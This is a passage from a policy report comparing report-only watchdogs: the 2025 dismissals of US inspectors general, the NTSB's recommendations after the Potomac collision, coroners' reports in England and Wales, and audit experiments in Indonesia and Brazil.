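On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the lawsuit that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*, each received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities" and then lost access to agency computers and buildings. Eleven of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments lost their jobs. Trump called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do" and said that he did not know the inspectors general, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or were not doing their job.

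The one precedent was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed the inspectors general he had inherited and later rehired some of them, but the Act did not then require 30 days' notice. Since then, inspectors general had customarily stayed on when the presidency changed hands.

In February 2025 the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, published a report on the damage done by the administration's funding freeze and mass layoffs there. Trump dismissed him the next day. Trump had already dismissed 17 inspectors general in January, so some accounts give the total as 18. Eichenthal and colleagues call the USAID dismissal retaliation. One of them, Lucy Lang, is New York State's inspector general and so has an interest in the matter, but the timing is hard to explain in any other way. The January dismissals don't point to retaliation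 in the same way, because Trump dismissed all 17 at once with the same brief explanation.

### What the court could do

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them. An injunction requires harm that money can't repair, and Trump could have dismissed them again after notifying Congress and waiting 30 days. Reyes held that being unable to do their jobs for 30 days "is not irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports.

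Her reasoning shows a weakness in any protection that consists only of a delay. The notice rule gives Congress a month's warning if the president obeys it, but if the president ignores it, the month will have passed by the time a court rules, leaving almost nothing to restore. The law would have needed a sanction, such as a rule that a dismissal without notice has no effect and that the inspector general keeps access to the building and the files until the notice period ends.

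Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional. The administration has a serious argument that Congress can't restrict the president's power to dismiss executive officials. The Constitution vests executive power in one elected president, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to the president, and the president can ensure this only with the power to dismiss them. Voters can't directly remove an inspector general who is lazy, biased or wrong, so their remedy is to vote out a president who protects one.

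On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It voted six to three to overturn a 1935 precedent and strike down a law that barred presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without a cause such as neglect of duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court relied on the commission's power to make binding regulations, judge cases and sue in the government's name. The dissenting justices objected that the Constitution does not mention a removal power and that its early interpreters disagreed about that power.

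*Slaughter* does not settle the inspectors' case. Inspectors general make no regulations and judge no cases, although their subpoenas and arrests look like executive power. The notice rule also lets the president dismiss them for any reason, as long as he gives Congress the reason first. A government lawyer could reply that even 30 days is too long for a president to keep an official he no longer trusts. The ruling seems more damaging to Eichenthal and colleagues' proposal to let presidents dismiss inspectors general only for cause. Some supporters of inspectors general already dislike that idea because it would make a bad inspector harder to remove.

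After *Slaughter*, both sides prepared to ask Reyes for a final judgment without a trial. On 20 July 2026 she told them to arrange a conference for the week of 24 August on their motions. She had already refused a permanent injunction, so the inspectors are now mainly seeking remedies such as back pay.

### Fewer staff and fewer reports

When the inspector general of a large department leaves, a deputy normally takes over at once as acting head, so the office keeps working. In 2016 the inspectors' council told Senate leaders that a permanent inspector general has more authority to set policy and will always seem more independent. An acting one who wants the permanent job also has a reason not to annoy the people who could give it. But some inspectors general and staff surveyed for a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said that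 acting heads have the same legal powers and are usually career staff who care about independence. These are all insiders' opinions, and they are weak evidence of how a vacancy affects an office's output.

The Congressional Research Service describes inspector general vacancies in 2025 and 2026 as persistently high, partly because the president was slow to make nominations and the Senate was slow to consider them. Some offices also now have political appointees in management posts below the inspector general, a marked break with earlier practice. *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, reports that Senate committees held hearings or votes on nominees for six inspector general posts within a single week in early December 2026, before control of the Senate changes in January.

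In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funding, which shut it down for more than a month. The shutdown took offline the council's public library of inspectors' reports, the websites it hosts for several offices, and some of the web forms people use to report fraud. The budget office released money in November. Inspectors general kept all their legal powers, but for several weeks many had no easy way to publish reports or receive tips.

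The Partnership for Public Service compared the number of reports that inspectors general in Cabinet departments issued in the first half of fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to March 2026) with the average for 2020 to 2024. Eleven offices issued fewer audit reports than before, and two issued more. The number of audit reports fell by 15% on average and by 66% at the Department of Education. Investigative reports fell by 25% on average. By the end of May 2026 the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

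The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Reports fell by about twice as much as staff did. The Partnership says this is because inspectors general can mostly choose whether to open an investigation, so investigations are cut first when an office shrinks. This is plausible, since the law requires certain audits every year and the remaining staff still have to do them.

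The numbers cover only six months, and a government shutdown took up 43 days, nearly a quarter of that time. The shutdown may have delayed some reports, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 66%. A brief inspection of one building also counts as much as an audit of a whole department, though the Partnership sees little reason to think that offices have switched to fewer and larger projects. The effects of dismissing the inspectors general and losing staff cannot be separated, because the same offices experienced both, but the pattern across the three departments suggests that staffing matters a great deal.

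Reports for the second half of fiscal 2025 also took longer to reach the public, averaging 106 days, twice the usual time, again partly because of the shutdown. Most offices were back to normal for the next round. At the Department of Homeland Security, though, one report took nine months to appear, about five months longer than the law allows, and the following one was still missing in mid-August 2026. Because the agency head passes the reports on, outsiders can't tell whether the inspector general's office was late in finishing them or the department was late in releasing them.

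Inspectors general can also lose independence by cooperating with the administration they oversee. After pandemic relief programmes lost large sums to fraud, the Biden and Trump administrations both asked inspectors general to help design defences against it, and in March 2026 Trump included them in a new anti-fraud task force. Their experience is useful at the design stage because preventing a loss is cheaper than recovering it. But an inspector general who has helped to design a system may later have to audit their own work.

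### Who watches the inspectors

An inspector general can also be lazy, abusive or corrupt. The inspectors' council has an Integrity Committee that handles non-criminal allegations against inspectors general and their senior staff. Most of its members are inspectors general, with one member from the FBI and one from the government's ethics office. Like the inspectors general, the committee can only report. It sends its findings and recommendations to whoever appointed the accused official, and that person decides what to do. For the inspectors general of the large departments, that person is the president.

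According to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, opened 460 cases for review and completed 15 investigation reports. These figures alone do not prove neglect, since some complaints are baseless or concern people outside the committee's remit.

The committee's programme manager sorts the incoming complaints, and its rules called for a lawyer to review each one the manager marked as frivolous. In January 2021 the committee's chair dropped the lawyer's review without recording the decision. From then on the manager alone decided which complaints were frivolous, and those complaints stayed in a subfolder of the manager's email. As with the automated filters on AI companies' flags, nearly all the real decisions were made at the first sorting, without review.

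Cases that got past this stage often moved slowly. GAO estimated that only 24% met all the deadlines for opening and review. The law gives the committee 150 days to complete an investigation, but the five that GAO examined, a third of all those completed, took between 427 and 1,246 days. These five were not a random sample.

The committee has a small staff and has to find an inspector general's office willing to lend it investigators. That office promises monthly progress reports, but 37 of the 90 due in the five investigations never arrived, and committee officials told GAO that they could not force anyone to send them. The committee's case files also contained no evidence that it had checked whether the borrowed investigators were independent of the people they were investigating.

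In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report differed from the investigating office's conclusions. In one of these, investigators thought an official had probably abused their authority and behaved inappropriately. The committee decided the evidence did not support either allegation and gave no reason for disagreeing. The committee may have been right, since it had heard the official's response and had its own lawyers. But the person who decides on a punishment receives both documents and can't tell why they differ.

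During GAO's review, the committee's lawyer said the committee had recently decided to tell assisting offices to stop stating whether they thought an allegation was proved. This would end the contradictions between the two reports, but it would also remove readers' only sign that the people who gathered the evidence had reached a different conclusion. GAO instead recommended that the committee explain each disagreement, restore the second review of frivolous complaints and supervise its investigations more closely. The council agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. In July 2026, a month after GAO published them, House Republicans proposed a bill that would abolish the council.

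## Accident investigators and coroners

Air-crash investigators in the United States and coroners in England and Wales both look into deaths partly to prevent more of them. They can only report, but the law requires the recipient to reply by a deadline and, if it won't act, explain why. The American investigators usually get a reply, and often get what they asked for some years later. Roughly a quarter of coroners' reports have no published reply.

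### An investigator outside the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and major railway, road, pipeline and marine accidents. Congress set it up in 1967 alongside the new Department of Transportation and made it a fully separate agency in the 1970s. The separation matters most in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department, writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control, so a crash investigation can easily become an investigation of the FAA.

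The Board works mainly through recommendations. Roggow (2025) reports in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* that it has issued more than 15,500 since 1967, nearly 6,000 of them on aviation. When a recommendation goes to the Department of Transportation, federal law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. It must also give a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and reasons for refusing the rest. The FAA keeps a public database of its correspondence with the Board.

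The Board then grades the reply and publishes the grade in NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Database*, which anyone can search. A new recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". It becomes "Open—Acceptable Response" if the recipient's plan would satisfy the Board, or "Open—Unacceptable Response" if the recipient disagrees, or agrees but takes too long. The Board closes a recommendation as unacceptable once it has no more evidence to offer and thinks further letters would be useless. It uses "Closed—Reconsidered" when the recipient persuades it that its idea would not work or would create other problems.

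The Board judges the recipient in public and can lower the grade if nothing happens. Few report-only bodies go this far. Queensland's auditors, for example, let public bodies assess their own progress.

### What the acceptance rate hides

For two decades the Board reported an acceptance rate of about 82% for its safety recommendations. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate rises from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.2% in 2008 and never exceeds 82.5%. These figures are probably running totals since 1967, because results for separate years would vary more. If so, one bad year would hardly have changed the reported rate.

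In a more recent and more detailed study, Roggow examined all 187 aviation recommendations that the Board issued from 2015 to 2019, about 70% of which went to the FAA. He looked up their status on 31 January 2025, when even the newest were about five years old.

| Status in January 2025 | What it means | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable | The recipient did what the Board asked, or something as good or better | 80 |
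| Closed, unacceptable | The recipient did not, and the Board gave up or issued a new recommendation | 29 |
| Closed, other | The Board reconsidered, or the recipient no longer existed | 9 |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient has a plan that the Board approves of | 55 |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow | 14 |

Recipients had carried out 80 of the 109 recommendations that ended in a clear success or failure, or 73%. That is the fairest rate to compare with the old 82% if the old rate counted only closed cases. Of the full 187, recipients had accepted 135, or 72%, but had carried out only 80, or 43%. The other 55 accepted recommendations are in the fourth row. For these, the recipient has agreed and the Board approves of the plan, but the work is still unfinished after at least five years.

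Regulators act on some recommendations almost at once. In 2018 the Board urgently asked the FAA to ban commercial open-door flights on which passengers wore harnesses they could not quickly release. The FAA issued the ban three days later. It affected few operators and required no new rule for the rest of the industry.

The Board has had a much harder time with charter flights. After a charter jet crashed in Akron, Ohio, in 2015, it asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on aircraft of this kind, and it has since repeated the request five times. *Up in the Air*, an investigation by the broadcaster InvestigateTV with Indiana University (Featherston, Sterman and colleagues), counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the Board to repeat its concerns. Nine of them were in the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The Board wants operators to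 use the recordings to catch dangerous habits early, but a recorder doesn't prevent a crash by itself, so the FAA couldn't necessarily have prevented all 19 deaths. In 2024 the FAA did make a related rule that charter operators must have a formal system for managing safety, but only after the Board had repeated that request seven times.

Cost explains many of the refusals. Featherston and colleagues found that the Board had sent the FAA 1,396 aviation recommendations since 2000 and had marked nearly a quarter as closed with unacceptable action or superseded after a later crash. The word "cost" appeared in the correspondence on 90 recommendations for which the Board had graded the FAA's response unacceptable. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that the FAA has to show that a new rule is worth its cost, while the Board can recommend whatever it likes.

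The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so it values avoiding a crash that kills 67 people at nearly $900 million. Leaving aside injuries and damage, a rule that costs airlines and aircraft owners $2 billion would have to prevent more than two such crashes for its benefits to exceed its costs. This is a defensible way to make rules, so a regulator that refuses a safety recommendation isn't necessarily indifferent to safety.

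But the FAA has also failed to satisfy the Board on requests that cost very little. In 2016 the Board asked the FAA and three organisations that run control towers under contract to use recent midair collisions as examples when training controllers. The Board was satisfied with the three contractors' responses but not with the FAA's.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest American air accident since 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

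The helicopter was on a published route that ran along the river and under the approach to one of the airport's runways. In March 2025 the Board reported that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a descending plane. In existing flight data, it also found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

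The FAA could have run the same analysis at any time. Warnings had accumulated for more than a decade, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026), a report on the Board's final meeting about the crash. BoltFlight's *FAA ignored longstanding warnings on Reagan National flight paths* dates the first warning about the helicopter route to 2013. After the crash, the Board made an urgent recommendation to keep helicopters off that stretch of the river when planes were using the runway, and the FAA did so within days.

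In January 2026 the NTSB's Board determined the probable cause and blamed the FAA for the main failures its investigators had found. The FAA had put the helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed its helicopter routes or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision near the airport. The Board also found systemic failures in the Army. It then made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

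One of the 50 recommendations was that the FAA require ADS-B In, which the Board has wanted since 2008. Aircraft in busy American airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In, which receives these signals and shows the pilot where nearby aircraft are. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In. Nobody can be certain what the pilots would have done with the extra warning. The Army crew also had ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons, although this was a training flight. Investigators found that the helicopter's equipment would not have worked anyway.

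The FAA had received requests about ADS-B In for 17 years, and its failure to act on them became part of the Board's official explanation of the crash. Although the duty to reply had not secured the equipment, it had put the FAA's refusal on record, so nobody could say after the crash that the regulator had never considered the idea.

### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

After the crash, the argument moved to Congress, which can order the FAA to do what the Board can only recommend. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out. The House took up a longer bill, the ALERT Act, which its supporters presented as a response to all 50 of the Board's recommendations.

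The NTSB reviewed the House bill line by line and concluded that it would not make ADS-B In mandatory in any of the five kinds of airspace where the Board wanted it. According to the Board, the bill covered only some aircraft and required them to have equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, but did not require pilots to have it working. The bill also left important decisions to a committee of interested parties and required the FAA's final rule to incorporate whatever the committee recommended.

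Much of the bill followed the same pattern. The Board had recommended limits on how long air traffic supervisors can work at a position without a break, and the bill permitted the FAA to review the matter, which it could already do. The Board had recommended better collision alerts for controllers, and the bill set up a task force to write a framework for them. The bill required the FAA only "to seek" an agreement with a research centre for a risk-assessment tool. The Board credited the bill with fully implementing a few recommendations, including one to reassess how many planes the airport can handle. Counting the recommendations the bill mentioned would have greatly overstated its strength.

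The House's approach has some merit. A one-sentence recommendation doesn't settle what equipment a fifty-year-old private plane should carry or who should pay for it, and a committee that includes manufacturers and pilots may produce a rule that works better. But the FAA had had time to consult them since 2008. The Board suggested that Congress simply order the FAA to carry out the recommendation, citing it by number, as Congress had done after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The Board's analysis may not fit every clause of the bill the House passed in April 2026, because bills often change before a final vote.

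After months of negotiations between the two chambers, lawmakers announced an agreement on civil aircraft on 17 November 2026 and a full one on 7 December, after settling what the armed forces would have to do. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the deal requires any aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to have working ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031. Larger aircraft will need built-in systems, while some others may use portable receivers. The military may no longer switch off ADS-B Out on routine or training flights, but keeps an exception for special missions. Auditors will compare how often government aircraft use the exception before and after the change, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

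By 7 December neither chamber had voted on the final text, which party leaders planned to attach to a larger bill. If it becomes law, the deadline for ADS-B In will fall 23 years after the Board began advocating it. The Board supplied the measure's content, but much of the pressure to pass it came from the victims' families, many of whom travelled to Washington repeatedly. In November they formed the shape of a plane around 67 empty chairs outside the Capitol. According to *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026), 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open in December. That isn't surprising after less than a year, but going by Roggow's figures, many will still be open in 2031.

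### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

A coroner is an independent judicial officer who investigates deaths that were violent or unnatural, had no known cause or happened in custody. Since 2013, a coroner whose investigation reveals a risk of further deaths has had to send a "prevention of future deaths report" to someone who may be able to reduce that risk. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, either describing what it has done or plans to do, or explaining why it plans to do nothing.

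On paper, this closely resembles the American rule, with a shorter deadline. But *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*, a study of inquests, points out that the law asks coroners to report concerns, not to recommend remedies, a difference people often miss. If a patient dies because a hospital ward did not see a laboratory's warning, an American-style recommendation might tell the hospital to install an alarm that staff must acknowledge. A coroner may report only that warnings can go unseen. The hospital knows its own systems and may find a better remedy than the coroner would, but it is much harder to tell later whether it did what the coroner wanted.

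Coroners issued 681 of these reports in 2024, up from 547 in 2023, according to Bevan Brittan's *Non responses to prevention of future deaths PFD reports*. The coroner can't compel a reply, punish a recipient for not sending one or comment on whether a reply is good enough. The coroner also can't take an unanswered report to a parliamentary committee, as the British ombudsman can. If a hospital writes back that it has already changed its procedures, the coroner has no power to check. TLT, a law firm, notes that the coroner's involvement formally ends with the inquest.

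### How many replies arrive

Much of what the public knows about replies to coroners' reports comes from the Preventable Deaths Tracker, which the epidemiologist Georgia Richards founded to collect the reports from the judiciary's website. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, the tracker found no reply to 1,495 reports (28% of the total) and only some of the expected replies to another 741 (14%).

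Reply rates vary widely even among similar organisations. Richards (2024), in *Deaths in the NHS*, found published replies to 67% of reports at the two ambulance services with the highest rates, South East Coast and Yorkshire, but to only 35% in London. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of coroners' reports on blood-thinning drugs, found that health service bodies had answered 60 of the 118 reports they received, government bodies five of 17, and professional bodies four of 21.

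These figures count published replies, so coroners may have received some of the missing ones. The official list of non-responders suggests that this happens fairly often. The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, published the first list on 1 January 2025 and called a place on it a "badge of dishonour". It named 37 bodies that had failed to reply in 2024, 17 of them in healthcare, according to Ashfords' *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025). Coroners issued 681 reports that year, so 37 non-responders seems too few if a quarter of reports went unanswered. The two sources cover different periods and also count different things. The tracker counts replies found online, whereas the Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) includes only cases where a coroner's office has confirmed that it received no reply.

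The gap between the two should now narrow. Under a new policy in the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, coroners must send in each report once the deadline for replies has passed, along with any replies they have received. The list of non-responders also now appears every six months.

It isn't yet clear whether naming organisations has made them reply. TLT puts the tracker's figure for overdue replies at 25.2% on 1 July 2025, six months after the first list. That is slightly lower than the 28% of reports without an answer, but the two figures may not count the same thing, and a total that goes back to 2013 changes slowly. Even if every recipient had replied throughout a year with as many reports as 2024, the 28% would have fallen only to about 25%. A better test would compare replies due in the year before the first list with those due in the year after it.

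### What the replies promise

Organisations can reply to a coroner on time without addressing the coroner's concerns. Baker and colleagues read 210 replies to coroners' reports on deaths connected with mental health between 2010 and 2020. According to a summary in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, they found three recurring kinds of evasion. Some organisations sent generic answers, some cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and some blamed another organisation.

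An organisation can keep its name off the list of non-responders with a letter that promises nothing, so the list may improve the reply rate without making anyone safer. The Board's system has a grade for such letters, "Open—Unacceptable Response", which applies to replies that weren't good enough.

Checking what happens after a reply is harder still. In the Australian state of Victoria, public bodies must respond to coroners' recommendations. *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?* surveyed 153 organisations that had received recommendations, but only 90 took part. The findings relied on those 90 organisations' own accounts, and the other 63 may well have done less to act on the recommendations they received.

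No British government body checks nationally what happens after coroners' reports. On 18 September 2026 the Ministry of Justice told Parliament that it does not monitor this centrally and has no plans for a national strategy on learning from deaths (Roberts, 2026, *Publication alone can’t guarantee wider learning from student deaths*). The ministry pointed instead to bodies with their own expertise, such as the Department of Health and Social Care, which tracks the reports relevant to it and alerts regulators.

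### Why the same duty works differently

The clearest difference between the Board and coroners is that the Board has staff who keep following up by letter. Each recommendation in Roggow's sample generated between two and several dozen letters. The Board can also raise an old recommendation again after a new crash, as it did seven times over safety management at charter operators. A coroner sends one report, and after that only the bereaved family, a journalist or whoever runs the tracker is likely to pursue it. The IAPDC (2023), an official panel that advises on deaths in custody, asked the Ministry of Justice to pay for a yearly review of coroners' reports on such deaths, including the promptness and quality of the replies.

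The Board also deals with the FAA repeatedly, so the FAA knows that the Board will follow up on an evasive letter. There is little evidence that repeated contact helps coroners in the same way, though some organisations hear from them constantly. InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, an unofficial website that counts published replies, shows that the Department of Health and Social Care, which the ministry held up as an example, has received 803 reports, more than anyone else, and has answered 60%. NHS England has received 507 and answered 62%, while the prison and probation service has received only 166 but answered 78%.

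The deciding factor may be whether the sender also keeps track of past exchanges. Coroners work in dozens of separate areas, and each may write to the department only occasionally, so ignoring one has few consequences for the department's next exchange. The Board is one organisation with a shared file, and it keeps a recommendation open until its members vote to close it.

The Board's reputation for expertise probably helps it too. Its investigators specialise in transport and can compare one crash with thousands of others, which is how they found the 85 near misses over the Potomac. Coroners handle every kind of death and usually see only the case in front of them, so a hospital manager can more plausibly tell a coroner that the problem was a one-off. The Board also issued only about 37 aviation recommendations a year in Roggow's period, while coroners sent out 681 reports in 2024. An organisation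 that receives hundreds of warnings has to decide which ones deserve serious work.

This comparison doesn't show which feature matters most, because the two systems differ in all of them. Aviation has a single national regulator and an industry that loses customers when planes crash, while coroners write to thousands of organisations, some with little money. It is fairer to compare ambulance services with one another, because they do similar work under the same duty and receive reports from the same kind of official. The best still replied almost twice as often as the worst, so much must depend on whether someone at the service has the job of answering.

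Regulators give coroners one way around their lack of enforcement power. According to DAC Beachcroft's *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026), reports about health and social care also go to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers and can take action against them. A hospital that ignores the coroner may then have to explain itself to the commission. But InquestIQ shows that the commission's own replies are overdue for 78 of the 153 reports addressed directly to it.

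## Experiments with audits and auditors

Watchdogs are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. Economists have avoided this problem by using lotteries to study audits of village roads in Indonesia, town halls in Brazil and factories in India. If chance decides who gets an audit, those who get one should otherwise resemble those who don't, so a large difference that appears later is probably due to the audit.

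### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit would reduce theft from road projects in 608 villages on Java. In 2003, each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money came from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan, and a typical grant of about $8,800 was more than a village's normal annual budget. Before building began, Olken's team told 283 of the villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other 325 kept the usual audit chance of about 4%. Olken assigned whole subdistricts at random, in case fear of the auditors spread between villages.

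The villages had to account for every rupiah, so anyone who stole money had to record it as spending on materials or labor that never went into the road. After the villagers finished building, engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other people asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears without theft. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

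In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit, a reduction of nearly a third. The result for roads alone is somewhat fragile, since the reduction shrinks to 4.8 percentage points in one of Olken's three statistical comparisons. When he includes culverts, retaining walls and other small works, the reduction is about nine points in all three.

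The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Villages that had already had an audit during construction did no better than villages that had only received the warning. The prospect of an audit seems to have changed behaviour before the auditors reported anything, which is the deterrence that Abram and Antonia Chayes described.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because an audit didn't guarantee punishment. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but usually it was poor paperwork, such as a badly kept ledger or missing tender documents, which is suspicious but rarely enough to convict anyone. Few village officials were prosecuted in any case. The more realistic threat was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and a village head might then lose the next election. Where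 the head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that the threat of an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

Some of the benefits to officials may have taken another form. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay in audited villages than in unaudited ones, a large increase when only 30% of households had anyone working on it. Olken found no similar increase for other well-connected villagers, which makes favouritism a likelier explanation than relatives being more reliable workers.

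Even so, the audits seem to have been worth the money. Each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken estimated the net gain at roughly $245 per village after allowing for taxes, villagers' time and longer-lasting roads.

### When villagers did the checking

Olken also tried a cheaper kind of oversight in the same villages. Officials already had to explain their spending at public meetings, but few people attended without a written invitation, and the village head controlled the invitations. In a random two-thirds of the villages, the researchers had 300 or 500 invitations handed out before each meeting. Half of these villages also got anonymous comment forms, which a researcher collected and summarised aloud at the meeting.

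The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40%, and villagers returned hundreds of comments. But missing spending fell by only about two or three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The meetings had power over the money, because officials couldn't receive the next instalment of the grant until a meeting had approved their accounts. But villagers rarely used that power, and took serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier, at only 3% of meetings. The comment forms raised this by 1.5 percentage points.

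The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken's explanation is that a labourer who has lost a day's pay has a personal reason to complain, whereas a thin layer of gravel harms each person too little for anyone to object.

When schools distributed the comment forms, the forms reduced missing spending by between five and nine percentage points, though not every version of the estimate is statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, they did not reduce it, and the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. The heads had probably given the forms to people who liked the project, so they could weaken the oversight without bribing or threatening anyone.

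### Brazil's mayors and voters

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using public lotteries, held alongside the national lottery, to choose municipalities for audit. The federal comptroller's office sends 10 to 15 auditors to each chosen municipality for a week or two to examine how the mayor has spent federal money. It then sends a report to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the local council, and publishes the findings.

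In São Francisco do Conde, for example, auditors found that the town had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and had paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor's family a flat worth 600,000 reais.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) studied how voters responded to such reports. Among 373 first-term mayors eligible for re-election in 2004, they compared those whose towns were audited before the election with those whose towns were audited afterwards. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election.

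That average combined good news about some mayors with bad news about others. Among mayors with two recorded violations, an audit before the election reduced the chance of re-election by seven percentage points, or 17%. With three violations the reduction was almost 14 points. Local radio made voters' reactions stronger. In towns with one station, a report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 11 points, while a report of no corruption raised it by 17 points.

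Ferraz and Finan infer that voters already assumed their mayor was somewhat corrupt, so an audit report hurt the mayor only if it was worse than they expected. The same findings could therefore hurt a mayor with a clean reputation and help one whom voters believed to be very corrupt.

The lottery randomized when a town was audited, but not how corrupt its mayor was or whether it had a radio station. Towns with radio might differ in other ways that affect voting. The results held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population, political competition and other media, which makes it less likely that such differences explain them.

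### Brazil's mayors and the courts

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether an audit affected a town afterwards. The audit lottery sometimes drew the same town twice, so they could compare towns being audited again with towns being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns, which were also 20% more likely to see later legal action.

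Mayors also seemed to learn from audits nearby. Avis and colleagues found that in places with local media, each additional neighbouring town audited reduced corruption by about 7.5%. They found no sign that mayors had just become better at hiding corruption. However, they measured corruption by counting irregularities, so 1,200 reais withdrawn without a receipt counts as much as a rigged contract.

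To estimate why corruption fell, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a mayor's choices. In the model a mayor chooses an amount of effort, e, to put into corruption. More effort brings in more money, but it also makes legal action more likely and the penalty heavier. A second-term mayor, who can't stand again and so has no voters to fear, chooses e to maximise

e − p·e·(b₀ + b₁·e).

Here p·e is the chance of legal action and b₀ + b₁·e is what it would cost the mayor. The best choice is

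e = (1 − b₀·p) / (2·b₁·p),

which gets smaller as p rises. The link to audits is p = γ₀ + γ₁·q, where q is the chance of an audit and γ₁ measures how much an audit adds to the risk of legal action. If audits never led to legal action, γ₁ would be zero and q would disappear from the formula. The second-term mayor would then steal exactly as much however often the auditors came.

With this model, Avis and colleagues attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences. Mayors had reason to fear a conviction, which bars them from running for office for at least five years. Courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 but more than 400 in 2009, though the comptroller's audits were only one cause of that increase.

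The 8% comes from a straightforward comparison of towns, but the 72% depends on the model being roughly right. The model also has no separate term for shame. Avis and colleagues mention reputational damage as another cost that doesn't depend on elections, so some of what they call legal costs may be shame.

The audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poor storage of medicines. The auditors reported those faults too, but a mayor is much less likely to be taken to court for storing medicines badly than for stealing them. This fits the idea that mayors responded to penalties, though incompetence may also be harder to correct than theft.

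The threat of an audit also worked in Brazil. In 2009 the comptroller's office warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. According to a summary by Avis and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

### Puerto Rico's election timetable

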